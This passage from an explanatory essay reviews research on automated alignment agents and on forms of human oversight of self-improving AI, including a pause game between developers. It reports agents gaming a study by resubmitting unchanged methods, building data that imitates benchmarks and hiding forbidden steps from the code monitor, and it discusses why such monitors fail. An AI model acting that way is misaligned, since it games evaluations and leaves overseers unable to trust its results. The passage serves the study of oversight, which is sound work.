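If people are slow and tired, AI agents might do some of the safety work instead. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study with authors from Anthropic and UC Berkeley, describes agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 that were given the task of reducing ten kinds of failure in small language models. The failures included deception, unsupported claims, and sycophancy, which here meant giving in to a user's mistaken belief.

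For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. Once an automatic monitor had approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes, and a separate evaluator scored it on three to five benchmarks. On each benchmark, the score was how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the method closed. The evaluator combined these scores with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. A method that closed 64, 64 and 8 percent of the three gaps would score 32 percent, compared with 45 percent for an ordinary average. The evaluator also disqualified methods that clearly reduced the model's general abilities.

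The agents improved the scores for all ten failures. In every case, the top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never optimised for. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Optimising against a single benchmark, however, did not produce results that generalised.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years of experience in AI safety and had up to eight hours for each idea. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts and so benefited from luck. In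 a separate test, giving agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

People defined success in the study by picking the ten failures, the benchmarks, the abilities to protect and the shortcuts to forbid. They also picked a problem that already had good public benchmarks. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find. The study is good evidence that agents can search for methods. It did not test whether they would notice a failure that nobody had named, or whether they could settle a dispute about what should count as a failure.

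Some agents cheated even though success was defined in advance. The researchers detected and excluded cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs, or about 38. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Others built training data that imitated a benchmark, or hid a forbidden step from the monitor that checked their code. The monitor ran on the same model as the agents, so it may have had the same blind spots. Any cheating that went undetected is not included in the 2.4 percent.

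### Errors that nobody notices

Honest agents could also mislead people. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to establish that the next one is safe. The work ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next system is not scheming, that is, not covertly pursuing a hidden objective. They argue that this assessment could be convincing and badly wrong even if the agents doing the research are not scheming.

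The difficult tasks are those that have no clear criteria and that people systematically misjudge. One is deciding what an honesty test reveals about a system that could do serious harm, since nobody can safely give the system a chance to do that harm and watch what happens. Another is combining evidence that shares weaknesses. Suppose three tests each miss a scheming system 20 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three miss it 0.8 percent of the time. If there is instead a 5 percent chance that all three fail because they rest on the same false assumption, each test's miss rate can still be 20 percent, but the chance that all three miss the system is about 5.4 percent. An assessment that treated the errors as independent would understate the risk almost sevenfold, even though every test result was reported accurately.

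Bowkis and colleagues expect such errors to be harder to find in work by AI agents than in work by people. Training agents to win approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents also make unfamiliar mistakes. An agent might, for example, reveal a test's purpose to the model being tested by naming a file "scheming_test.py". Agents that share weights and training data are likely to repeat each other's errors, and their arguments may eventually become too difficult for people to follow.

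Scientists often recover from bad judgment. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiment and a better theory led them to drop the idea. Alignment researchers may not get the same chance, because a mistaken safety assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

Bowkis and colleagues expect systematic errors from people as well, so their argument does not simply support more human approval. It also undermines the idea that a safety assessment becomes trustworthy once a person has signed it. They conclude that agents must learn to do the difficult tasks reliably. The two main routes they see are training on easier tasks in the hope that the skill carries over, and breaking difficult judgments into parts that people can check. Neither route has been fully worked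 out yet.

Conitzer objects to the plan at a more basic level, calling fully automated alignment research "a contradiction in terms". If people hand over all the work, building the last automated researcher is their final piece of alignment work. If that system has the wrong aims, nobody will be in a position to correct it later. Conitzer allows for one possible exception, a system that could simulate people faithfully and so keep getting something like human input. Nobody can build that now, and a less faithful simulation would depend on a learned model of people that could be wrong.

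Conitzer thinks people must stay involved, partly because AI models have recently failed in ways that people may not have clearly anticipated. But the process could become too fast or too complicated for them. They might go on approving steps they no longer understand because the system argues that the steps are safe. Conitzer asks how people would resist such an argument if experienced judges already tend to defer to a simple program that labels a defendant "high-risk". In the extreme case, the system might use concepts that people don't have, and people could no more give a useful opinion than a dog could on whether its family should move to Japan or Turkey.

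So oversight could be necessary even when the loop runs too fast for people to provide it. A developer who accepts this has to slow the loop until people can follow the decisions that matter, because adding a reviewer won't solve the problem.

### Four kinds of oversight

"Keeping a human in the loop" can refer to at least four different jobs:

| Job | What people decide | How often | Main weakness |
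|---|---|---|---|
| Approving every change | Whether this version may replace the last | Constantly | Fatigue and deference to the system |
| Auditing samples | Whether accepted changes are as good as the gate indicates | Regularly | Rare faults may not be in the sample |
| Revising the standard | What the invariants and metrics should be | Occasionally | Reviewers may be misinformed or open to influence |
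| Stopping the process | Whether the loop should run at all | Rarely, one hopes | Competitors may carry on |

The five-step argument does not support having a person approve every change. Its premises concern the standard, and a gate can apply a good standard without a person. The evidence on fatigue counts against human approval of every change, at least when there are many changes. Human approval still makes sense for a few changes that are unusual or hard to undo. Similarly, the Infinity Machine's gate held suspiciously large gains for a person to examine.

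People can't know that a rule has become outdated unless they audit what the system is doing under it. If auditors examine 300 randomly chosen accepted changes and find nothing wrong, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of all accepted changes are faulty. If they recognise only half the faults they see, that limit rises to 2 percent. Even a 1 percent limit would allow almost 1,000 faulty changes among 100,000. Audits are therefore good at revealing common faults and gradual decline, but they can easily miss a single disastrous change.

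The argument directly supports the power to revise the standard. People can also make these revisions slowly, with time to gather evidence and hear from those affected. To do this well, they need more than formal permission. Chai lists three conditions for a correctable system: people can see and interpret its current state, drift produces signals they can detect, and the system responds as intended when they adjust it. The nurses' case fails the second condition because the metric went up and nothing alerted the board.

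The ability to stop the system matters because revising its rules takes time. If the board learns about the inferences in March and doesn't agree on a new rule until June, the system could make many more changes under the old rule before then. Stopping the system also requires less knowledge than revising a rule, since people can see that a rule is wrong before they know what should replace it.

A developer may not achieve much by stopping its own self-improvement loop if others keep going. Conitzer illustrates this with a game between two developers. Running a self-improvement process gives a developer a benefit of 1, but if either developer runs one, both suffer an expected damage of 1.5. In this version, a second process adds no further damage, so a developer that runs one gets −0.5 whether or not the other does. If neither runs one, both get 0. A developer that stops alone gets −1.5,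 because it suffers the damage without the benefit. Each developer therefore does best to stop if the other stops, and to continue if the other continues.

The result depends on the assumption that a second process adds no risk. If the damage from the two processes adds up, running one leaves a developer 0.5 worse off whatever the other developer does, so it is worth stopping even if the other continues. Conitzer thinks the truth is probably somewhere between these two cases. To the extent that the risk is shared, developers need an agreement with their competitors as well as a working switch. Conitzer notes that Anthropic's post on recursive self-improvement, *When AI Builds Itself*, encourages work on ways to slow down or pause the technology.
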